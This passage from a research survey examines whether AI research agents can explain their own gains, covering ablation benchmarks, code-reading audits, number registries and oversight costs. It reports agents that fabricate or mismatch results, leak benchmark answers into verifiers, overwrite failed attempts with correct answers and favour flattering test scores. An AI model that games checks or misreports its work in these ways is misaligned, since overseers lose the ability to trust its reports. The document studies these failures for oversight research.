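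The same mistake would lead an agent to misread an ablation. If an agent removes a part and sees no significant drop, the part may be useless, or the test may have been too small to detect its effect. An agent that treats every inconclusive ablation as proof of no effect will underrate small but real improvements, and may delete them.

Agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, a service received too many requests and returned thousands of error messages, which the agents plotted as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The errors, not the method under study, caused the drop in scores.

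Still, the agents reported that their main hypothesis was supported in only 22.6% of the studies. The public corrections in the first laboratory often came within hours of the original announcement. Maier adds that negative results earned the same credit as positive ones in this community, which may have made candour easier. Human operators chose the topics and budgets, so these agents' habits may not carry over to a company that needs a higher score.

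### Reviewers who run the code

The same community kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this makes invented numbers easy to find. It is more likely to miss a real number that an agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes this error from invention. The ledger also cannot show that the explanation attached to a correct number is true.

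Invented or mismatched numbers are common enough to make it worth checking agents' papers against their files, though the frequency depends heavily on the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 papers each and compared the reported results with the files. They found mismatches in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the estimated average for human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. The two kinds of review used different systems and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

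In the 936-agent experiment, one laboratory founded a journal whose referees were agents that read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 misleading drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 honest, corrected versions because those versions openly discussed the limitation.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees had called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those they had called minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees' judgment of which criticisms mattered was better than chance, but only running the scripts showed which ones overturned the conclusion.

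Reading the code also exposed false explanations of high scores. The journal's agent editor inspected three submissions awaiting review and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. All three submissions credited a method with results that came from a leak or an overwrite.

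Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

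## Can agents plan, run and read their own ablations?

In the agents' journal, running scripts on the data showed which criticisms were right, which reading the text had not done. A research agent can test its own work the same way, by removing an edit and rerunning the experiment. For the test to be useful, the agent must choose a useful comparison, run it cleanly, understand the result and report it accurately. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately.

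### Choosing what to test

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can propose the ablations that researchers consider worth running. In the author task, a model reads a published paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. The answer key is the 230 ablations run in 83 papers. In the reviewer task, the model reads a whole submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and proposes two missing ablations. The answer key is the ablations that human reviewers requested for 350 submissions. A proposal matches an ablation in the key if it targets the same part of the method. In the author task, it must also change that part in a similar way.

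The table averages the two tasks.

| Model | Ablations in the key that it found | Proposals that matched the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 29% |
| o3-mini | 33% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 24% |

These models answered a single prompt. When they could work in steps and inspect the files with tools, GPT-5.4 performed about the same, while GPT-OSS-120B's share of ablations found fell to 20%. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the comparison, so the GPT-6 models may do better.

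Ten PhD students also tried the author task, on one paper each. Their F1 score, which combines the two columns of the table, was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The sample is small, and the students probably benefited from picking their papers from a list of 15.

A model could score badly for proposing good ideas that the original authors never tried, because those ideas aren't in the key. Abramovich and Chechik checked this on 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the key. Of the 47 that didn't, seven were valuable additions, so the incomplete key explains only a few of the misses.

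Models found removals much more easily than replacements. When a component needed a substitute, they tended to suggest another hyperparameter value instead of a meaningful alternative. This weakness matters less when an agent tests its own edits, because its change log lists the changes to test and the old code contains the replacements. In the example of the filter, the learning rate and the loss function, the agent only has to restore each one in turn. It still has to decide whether to retune the learning rate after restoring the old loss, which combinations to run and how many seeds to use. Abramovich and Chechik's benchmark grades only the idea for a comparison, so a high score would not show that an agent can make the comparison fair or large enough.

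### Running the experiments

Xia and colleagues built AblateCell, a biology agent that runs ablations on existing research code. They tested it on CPA, GEARS and BioLORD, three programs that predict how a cell's gene activity changes after an intervention such as switching off a gene.

The system first reproduces the published result, because otherwise a low score after removing a component might only mean that the program was badly installed. One agent plans the work, and another writes and debugs the code inside a sealed software environment.

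Each ablation then gets its own Git worktree, a separate working copy that starts from the same version of the code. Edits for one experiment can't affect another, and several experiments can run at once. When Xia and colleagues removed the worktrees, the system had to clean up between trials and took 79 minutes instead of 45, but it was just as accurate.

To choose the next experiment, AblateCell uses a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. The algorithm treats each family of related ablations as one machine. It tries every family once, starting with those that its background knowledge marks as promising, and then picks the family with the highest value of

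average reward + β × √(ln(T + 1) / n)

Here T is the number of ablations run so far, n is the number from that family, and β sets how strongly the system favours families it has rarely tried. After 20 runs, the second term is 1.23β for a family tried twice and 0.55β for one tried ten times. The reward is the absolute change in the score minus a penalty for computing time.

This reward works well for large effects, such as the 89.7% rise in prediction error when GEARS lost the component that passes information between related genetic changes. It works less well for small effects because it uses the absolute size of a change, which is never negative. If a component does nothing, noise alone gives it an average reward of about 0.8 standard deviations of the measured difference, before the compute penalty.

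AblateCell completed 88.9% of workflows without help, counting both the reproduction and the ablation. Six human experts completed 59.0%, but they were limited to two hours per task and five debugging attempts per experiment. AblateCell also had to name the five most important components of each program, and it agreed with a consensus of experts on 93.3% of them, equivalent to 14 out of 15. Choosing ablations at random gave 13.3% agreement.

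Much of that accuracy came from a database the developers supplied, built from papers and code about this kind of model. Accuracy fell to 70.0% without the database and to 53.3% without the bandit algorithm. The papers may already report which components matter, and the experts may have read them too. Xia and colleagues list the predefined knowledge as a limitation. An agent that has just invented a method has no literature on that method to consult.

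### Asking the agent or removing the code

The largest comparison between judgments about agents' own edits and the results of removing those edits comes from software engineering. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes that solve a task) by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the patch had not needed that block.

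On average, about 11% of the code blocks in agents' patches were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, and about 20% on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks. Human developers' patches for the same tasks had 14% and 21%, so developers leave unneeded code too. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

Goel and colleagues then asked the models to justify every block of their own patches and drop the ones they couldn't justify. This is close to asking for self-attribution, although the agent only has to identify edits that contributed nothing. They also tried a mechanical method that removes each block and leaves it out if the tests available to the agent still pass. They graded both methods against a stricter standard that also compares each block's behaviour with the developer's own fix.

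| | Agent reviews its patch | Remove blocks and rerun visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Dropped blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Judging by these figures, about one block in six was unneeded in the patches the agents reviewed, so dropping blocks at random would have been right about 17% of the time. When the agents dropped a block, they were right almost four times as often. But they defended nearly two thirds of the unneeded code. Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, which would be easy to recognise. The agents wrote 83% of it while constructing the fix, so they presumably had a reason for it at the time.

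Removal found more of the unneeded code but also deleted more code that mattered, mostly blocks for behaviour that no visible test covers. Similarly, a machine learning component may look useless because the benchmark doesn't measure what it improves. The two methods ran on different sets of patches, so the gap between them is approximate.

Even the answer key is imperfect. Goel and colleagues undid one block at a time, so when two blocks guard against the same error, undoing either one has little effect and both look unneeded.

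### Ablation tables with a trap

An agent can have complete results and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 short research tasks that they expected people to find easy and agents to get wrong. Two of the tasks are about reading ablations.

In the first, the agent is a co-author who receives a draft ablation table, the configuration files and the logs, and has to write a paragraph on what the ablation shows. According to the draft, accuracy rises from 61.2 to 66.2 with module A, to 67.2 after adding B and to 67.7 after adding C. A note next to the table gives the intended conclusion, that A contributes most. The table doesn't match the experiments the team actually ran. The agent can find the mismatch only by checking each row against the files, and it fails if it just writes up the table as given.

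The second task is set 18 hours before a deadline. The agent gets 150 logs and an excerpt from a paper about a method with three components that can each be on or off. The paper reports only six of the eight possible combinations, each averaged over 25 seeds.

| | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 0.601 | 0.679 |
| A on, B off | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| A on, B on | 0.902 | 0.981 |
| A off, B on | missing | missing |

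The excerpt claims that A is the main driver and that removing it lowers accuracy in all configurations. When B is off, A does add about 0.18, more than the 0.12 that B adds when A is on. But the table omits the row for B and C without A, the only one that could show what A adds when B is on. If that row scored 0.97, A would add only 0.011 to the full method, and B, which would raise the score from 0.679 to 0.97 without A, would look like the main driver. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every number in the table is correct. The agent has to identify the missing combinations and judge whether someone left them out to protect the claim.

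Both tasks belong to a category that tests awareness of research context. Sixteen pairings of harness and model passed between 44.1% and 64.7% of the tasks in it. Claude Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, scored highest both in this category and overall, with 68.3% overall. Of 20 configurations, including some older models, 80% passed a related task on discovering an interaction, but only 45% passed one on detecting inflated baselines. In another task, the agent reviewed a manuscript whose fabricated results all ended in the same digits, and only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed.

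These pass rates are rough because each configuration had one attempt per task and the graders looked for keywords. Wang and colleagues discuss a case in which a model correctly refused to falsify a result and left the data alone, but failed because its reply lacked an expected phrase such as "I will not".

### Keeping invented numbers out of the report

The last step is to write up the results. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through to a finished paper and controls which numbers the paper may contain. As experiments run, the system stores every measured value in a registry, under the condition that produced it. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. A separate program then extracts each number from the draft and looks for it in the registry under the right condition. The system rejects the draft if a number in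 the abstract or results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues ran the system with and without the registry on ten topics, taking the best of three attempts at each. The full system produced three papers that met the acceptance threshold of 5 out of 10, and the system without the registry produced five. A manual check then found that three of those five contained values that appear in no measurement record. With only ten topics, the difference in acceptances could easily be chance, but the check found the unsupported values directly in the papers. A supervisor who looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that the registry made the system worse.

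A paper can pass the registry's check with real measurements from an uninformative experiment. In one project, the system compared eight strategies for cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. The experiment failed to distinguish the strategies, giving identical results with zero bias for all eight. The paper still passed because the zeros were real measurements. In a second attempt, the system had human guidance to check that the strategies gave different outcomes, and the new experiment found differences.

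The registry would also pass an ablation that fails to disable the component it is meant to test, because the two identical scores were both actually measured. AutoResearchClaw guards against the simplest form of this error by checking whether two ablations have identical code before running any experiments.

### The weakest step

These studies use different tasks and measures, so we can't rank the steps by directly comparing scores across studies. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a rough comparison. In it, model judges graded three research systems, all running on GPT-5.3-codex, on the same 25 topics.

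| System | Writing code | Running it | Analysing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw, without human help | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| AIDE-ML | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Every system scored lowest on analysis. The judges checked whether the conclusions rested on actual measurements, whether each hypothesis got an explicit verdict and whether the paper stated its limitations honestly. Failed runs may explain part of the shortfall, since they leave little to analyse. The criteria for analysis may also be harder to meet.

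Even so, reading the result is probably the weakest of the four steps for an agent explaining its own gain. The agent's edit history makes planning easier than in AblationBench, AblateCell ran most of its experiments successfully in a familiar field, and a registry can block invented numbers, but no comparable mechanism catches a misreading. In the *RSI-Atlas* pilot, the agent that drew the opposite conclusion from the one its ablation supported had chosen a suitable test, run it and got a valid result.

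### Ablation as a fixed stage

Some systems now run ablations routinely. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), an agent starts from a published method and revises its own version for up to 50 rounds, until it beats the original. A model then proposes ablations, and a coding agent runs them. The ablations therefore test a version that the system selected for its score, which may partly reflect luck. Miyai and colleagues still report problems with interpreting results and with fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect.

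In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system of the same name that also uses ablations to change the method. After the system picks its best idea, one agent plans ablations and another runs them. A critic then examines the results and either approves the method or asks for a revision, such as dropping a part that doesn't help. The system keeps the revision only if it performs better, and then plans new ablations for it. The ablation results also go to the agent that drafts the paper.

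This procedure should improve the explanation in one respect, because the ablations describe the current method rather than an earlier draft. But the system accepts a revision only if it scores higher. If an ablation shows that the method scores the same without a component, the system discards the simpler version and keeps the component. The paper may report the ablation honestly, but the drafting agent still has to describe and justify a component that doesn't improve the score.

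The reported successes also concern scores and presentation. ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems, and an automated reviewer not used in its development accepted 72.1% of the resulting papers. Nam and colleagues audited a sample of 50 papers, checking whether the scores could be reproduced, the code obeyed the task's rules, the references existed and the described method matched the code. All the scores could be reproduced, but only 39 of the 50 method descriptions matched the code before a repair agent corrected the rest. The audit did not test whether the ablations support each paper's account of why its method works.

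A built-in stage like this gives the agent the evidence it needs to attribute improvements correctly, but the selection rule rewards only a higher score. If the rule also kept the simpler version whenever repeated runs showed no meaningful loss, the system would remove components that its own ablations had shown to be useless, and would no longer have to explain them in the paper.

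## What oversight can and cannot take from an agent's explanation

A built-in ablation stage gives supervisors measurements of how changes affect the score. Without one, they have the score, logs and the agent's explanation of why the score rose, and they must decide how far to act on that explanation.

### The case for relying on explanations

The most obvious advantage of relying on an agent's explanation is that it saves time and compute. The agent writes the explanation in seconds, whereas removing ten changes one at a time, with three seeds per version, takes 33 training runs, including those for the version with all ten changes. Skipping those runs is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong explanation would also waste little time and compute. A team that spends a month training a large model because of a wrong explanation would have done better to do the 33 small runs.

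Agents' explanations can be more accurate than chance, as they were when AHE's agent predicted which tasks its edits would fix and when Goel and colleagues' coding agents identified unneeded blocks of their own code. But a supervisor's alternative to the agent's explanation is the judgement of a competent reader with the same files, and neither study measured how well such a reader would do. Good average accuracy is also weak evidence for any particular claim, and the same coding agents defended nearly two thirds of their unneeded code.

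An explanation can often be wrong and still save work by showing what to test first. Suppose one of ten changes produced the whole gain. Someone who tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average to find it. If the agent names the right change half the time, and the supervisor tests that change first, the average falls to 3.5. Even an agent that is right a quarter of the time lowers the average to 4.75.

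This seems to me​ the safest use of an explanation, because a test comes before anyone acts on it.

If Nisbett and Wilson's plausibility theory holds for agents, they will tend to name interesting changes and leave out routine ones, even when a routine one caused the improvement. A supervisor should therefore save some tests for changes the agent did not mention.

Agents also sometimes report evidence against their own explanations. They did so in all three contradicted cases of the *RSI-Atlas* pilot, but each time the agent had already run the ablation that exposed the contradiction. An agent that hasn't run such a test has no contrary result to report, so a report without contrary evidence may mean only that the agent didn't look for any.

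### The case against

Readers catch explanations that sound wrong, but they tend to miss false ones that fit what they already believe, such as the claim that a flexible spline beat a simpler transform. Supervisors have good reason to read the agent's own files, which often contain the contrary evidence, as Fei and colleagues found for most failures. But this helps only if the evidence exists. If the agent added a new filter and made two other changes in the same run, no file contains the score with those two changes but without the filter.

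Errors can also accumulate, because each round builds on the last. In the *RSI-Atlas* pilot, ablations overturned 25% of explanations. If each explanation has that chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that five in a row are all correct is 24%. With a 10% error rate, it is 59%.

A loop can still make progress without correct explanations, as long as it tests each edit and drops the bad ones. *AgentX* describes a system that rewrites its agents' instructions, where one edit lowered a coding score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. The developers attribute such drops to a judging model that misdiagnoses the original failure. The system runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and accepts an edit only if the score improves, so a misdiagnosis wastes some computing but does no lasting damage.

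This kind of test can't make up for experiments that an agent skips because of a wrong explanation. When a result contradicts a paper's central premise, AgentX stops testing every component from that paper. It did this with a paper called RankUp. The method's best result still lowered AUC by 0.0203, and the training logs contradicted the paper's explanation of why it should work. The decision may well have been right, but if it was wrong, later scores won't reveal the mistake, because AgentX no longer runs the experiments that could.

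Training may also reward reports for being persuasive, because graders who can't rerun the experiments will tend to prefer the explanation that sounds better. A model can learn to supply such explanations without intent to deceive.

The evidence that research agents favour explanations that read well is indirect. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two automated research systems choose which result to develop or report. They gave each system five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the order of the test scores alone, which a sound selection procedure should ignore. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but after the reversal it picked it in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to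 10%. The study measured a preference for good test scores rather than for explanations that read well, but similar pressure could act on both.

Developers could instead reward reports that match ablation results. Plunkett and colleagues' models became better at stating their decision weights after training on the correct answers. This method would need many ablations, and it would reward accuracy only on the kinds of claim that someone had tested.

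### Predictions that a log can contradict

Freezing an agent's reasons before the run, as Chen and colleagues did, stops the agent from fitting them to the score. But a correct forecast doesn't show which change caused an improvement, because two different edits can have the same forecast, as they did in AHE.

AgentX requires more specific predictions. Before a run, the agent lists the quantities that the training program must record, with the values it expects if the mechanism works and if it fails. For example, it might expect a gate, which controls how much of a signal passes through, to have an activation above 0.5 after step 1,000 if it works and near zero if it has collapsed. The system then checks that the code matches the plan and contains every listed quantity. If the agent can't satisfy both checks in three attempts, the round ends without a result.

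Ordinary code runs the job and reads the AUC from the log. A language model then compares the recorded values with the predictions, and the system credits the gain only if every link in the predicted chain of effects is verified.

This rule caught the gate that had raised AUC by 0.0003. The gate's recorded activation stayed near zero throughout training, because its starting values had shut it and a shut gate gets no learning signal. The gate can't have worked as planned, so the gain came from chance or from some other effect of the edit. The system's list of successful recipes requires a rise of more than 0.001, and that threshold alone would also have excluded this gain. But the threshold would not have located the fault, and repairing the fault led to the gain of 0.0022.

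A rule that the reviewing model must confirm every link can reject correct explanations. If a chain has five links and the model recognises each true link 90% of the time, a correct explanation will pass only 59% of the time. A wrong explanation can also pass, since a gate can be active and still contribute nothing.

AgentX therefore tests components separately at another stage. It switches on one component at a time, returns the other additions to their baseline versions, and accepts the component only if AUC rises in at least 24 of 32 experiments. If a useless component had an even chance of raising AUC in each experiment, it would pass about once in 290 attempts. That figure assumes the experiments are independent. If all 32 were compared with the same baseline run, and that run scored low by chance, they would all tend to overstate the component's benefit. The test also misses components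 that help only in combination with others.

Before a lesson can guide later rounds, AgentX requires evidence from at least two independent runs and a review by an agent whose only task is to refute the claimed mechanism. It attaches a warning to disputed lessons and permanently excludes refuted ones. The review's value depends on how well a model can judge an explanation.

### Access to logs and code

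A supervisor can also check the logs and code behind a report. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to find four kinds of fault in automated research projects. The model was given either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. There were 200 cases for each fault, half of them sound, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | Sound cases wrongly flagged with logs and code |
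|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing. Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why. They gave The AI Scientist v2 data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, it reported 100%. The system had often tested its methods on a subset of the data or on data it had made up, and the final papers did not always mention this.

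The auditor would be less useful in practice than the 74% suggests. Suppose 10 of 100 projects contain a fault. At the overall rates in the table, the auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. It can help choose which projects a person should read, but it isn't reliable enough to decide whether to reject one.

The researchers also created some of the faults themselves. When the systems had produced too few examples of a fault, such as training on test data, they inserted it into the code by hand and altered the logs to match. Yang and colleagues' detector for false work reports suggests that a newer auditor would probably do better.

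None of the four faults is a wrong causal explanation. The closest is reporting only the best results, which is how reruns inflated scores in InnovationEval, and the auditor detected a smaller share of these cases than of any other fault. Someone reading the logs can find that an agent ran a method many times and reported the luckiest run, but can't determine what a change contributed if the agent never ran the version without it.

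### A record of decisions

Logs can be too long for anyone to read. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work. Trattner points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped.

UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

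Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, doubts that it helps to require authors to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure doesn't make a journal any better at checking whether the results support the conclusions, and dishonest authors can leave the box unchecked. Both objections would also apply to a decision record that people fill in themselves.

The second objection is weaker for research agents, because the harness can record every file they open and every command they run, whether or not they mention it. It can also record which changes were run together, so a supervisor can see which ones were never tested separately. But the agent still has to explain its reasons, and Gema and colleagues found that models are less likely to mention an influence when it comes through a tool.

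The first objection stands because a decision record shows what the agent tried and expected, but only a controlled run can show what worked. *RSI-Atlas* therefore proposes a claim record that states whether such runs support the explanation. Trattner's proposal rests on argument rather than experiment. Luo and colleagues' comparison is the closest measured support for it, but their auditor had the full logs, and a short record might omit the detail that exposed a fault.

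### Whether another model can judge the explanation

Supervisors with too many reports to check may ask a second model which explanations to believe. The closest available test of how well a model can judge this measures a related skill.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

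With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

The human judgements used as the standard are also uncertain. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for confident judgements made after discussion, and 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it.

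A rerun can test a claim about why a score rose, whereas experts can disagree about a proposal indefinitely. Models might therefore find explanations easier to judge when they can see the results of reruns.

A judge that sees only an agent's explanation must go by how plausible it sounds. Supervisors should therefore also give the judge the controlled runs, or let it run its own, as the guest editor of the agents' journal did by turning referees' criticisms into scripts.

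### What an audit costs

Suppose an agent makes ten changes and reports that every one of them helped. A supervisor can check these claims by testing the full version against ten others, each with one change removed. With three seeds per version, this means 33 runs. The runs would take under three hours in total at five minutes each, as in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, but roughly 300 to 630 hours at 9 to 19 hours each, as in Amazon's recommender project.

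A supervisor who can't afford this could test a few changes chosen at random. If f of the ten claims are false and the supervisor tests k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one false claim is

1 − C(10 − f, k) / C(10, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Changes tested | Runs | If 1 claim is false | If 2 are false | If 3 are false | If 5 are false |
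|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 20% | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 12 | 30% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 5 | 18 | 50% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 10 | 33 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To catch a false claim, the supervisor must choose to test it and get a clear result. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. If the test compares the average of three runs with the change to the average of three without it, the difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. The test then has about an 80% chance of refuting a claim that a useless change added 3.5 points, and a 37% chance if the claim is 2 points.

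With two false claims and three tests, the chance of catching at least one false claim therefore falls from 53% to 44% for claims of 3.5 points, and to 21% for claims of 2 points. Extra runs of the full version are the most efficient remedy, because every comparison uses them. Running it nine times instead of three raises the chance of refuting a false 2-point claim from 37% to 52%.

Random tests are most useful for learning how reliable an agent is over many reports. Testing three claims in each of 50 reports would take 600 runs, compared with 1,650 for testing everything. If a quarter of the 150 claims were false, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, or more if false claims cluster in certain reports.

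When a decision depends on one particular claim, the supervisor should test that claim, because a random sample of three would include it only 30% of the time. The same 12 runs can cover four versions: the original, the original with the named change, the full version without it, and the full version. Comparing them shows how much the change adds alone and how much performance drops when it is removed from the full version. A large gap between the two figures would reveal an interaction with the other changes.

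### When the cause matters

Many decisions don't require an explanation. A team that only has to choose between the old version and the new one needs a reliable comparison of their scores. That requires repeated runs on data not used to select the winner, and a metric that measures what the team wants, unlike the one that led Amazon's agent to split books into useless groups.

AgentX uses this standard for its online experiments on the video app Kuaishou. It keeps a change only if the main measure improves by a minimum amount, the improvement is statistically significant, and no other important measure is unacceptably harmed. In three weeks, 10 of 374 ideas qualified for full release. The engineers could release those ten without knowing why they worked. The system does try to identify why ideas fail, and it stores the failures so that later rounds can avoid them.

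| Decision | What to verify |
|---|---|
| Release this exact version | Its score and possible harms |
| Accept an edit to an agent's harness | The new harness's score against the old one's |
| Use a recipe on another model that the team can test | The score on that model |
| Delete a component | The effect of removing it from the current version |
| Use one change in another project without testing it there | That the change caused the gain, and under what conditions |
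| Start a training run too expensive to repeat | Which changes caused the gain, and whether their effects persist as scale increases |
| Abandon a line of research | Why the experiments failed |
| Give later agents a lesson to follow | The cause that the lesson states |
| Announce a new discovery | The cause of the gain and the origin of the idea |

A direct test can sometimes replace a causal explanation. Chen and colleagues' agents developed their training methods on small models, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers tested this directly, so they did not need the agents' account of why the methods worked. If the larger models had been too big or expensive to test on, the researchers would have had to extrapolate, and a wrong explanation could have led them to carry over the wrong part of the method.

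Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they could measure whether a fix worked instead of relying on fallible human judgement. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass. Ablations help little with such tasks, since they also need a trustworthy score to compare. Supervisors may therefore have to rely most on the agent's explanation in the tasks where it is hardest to check.
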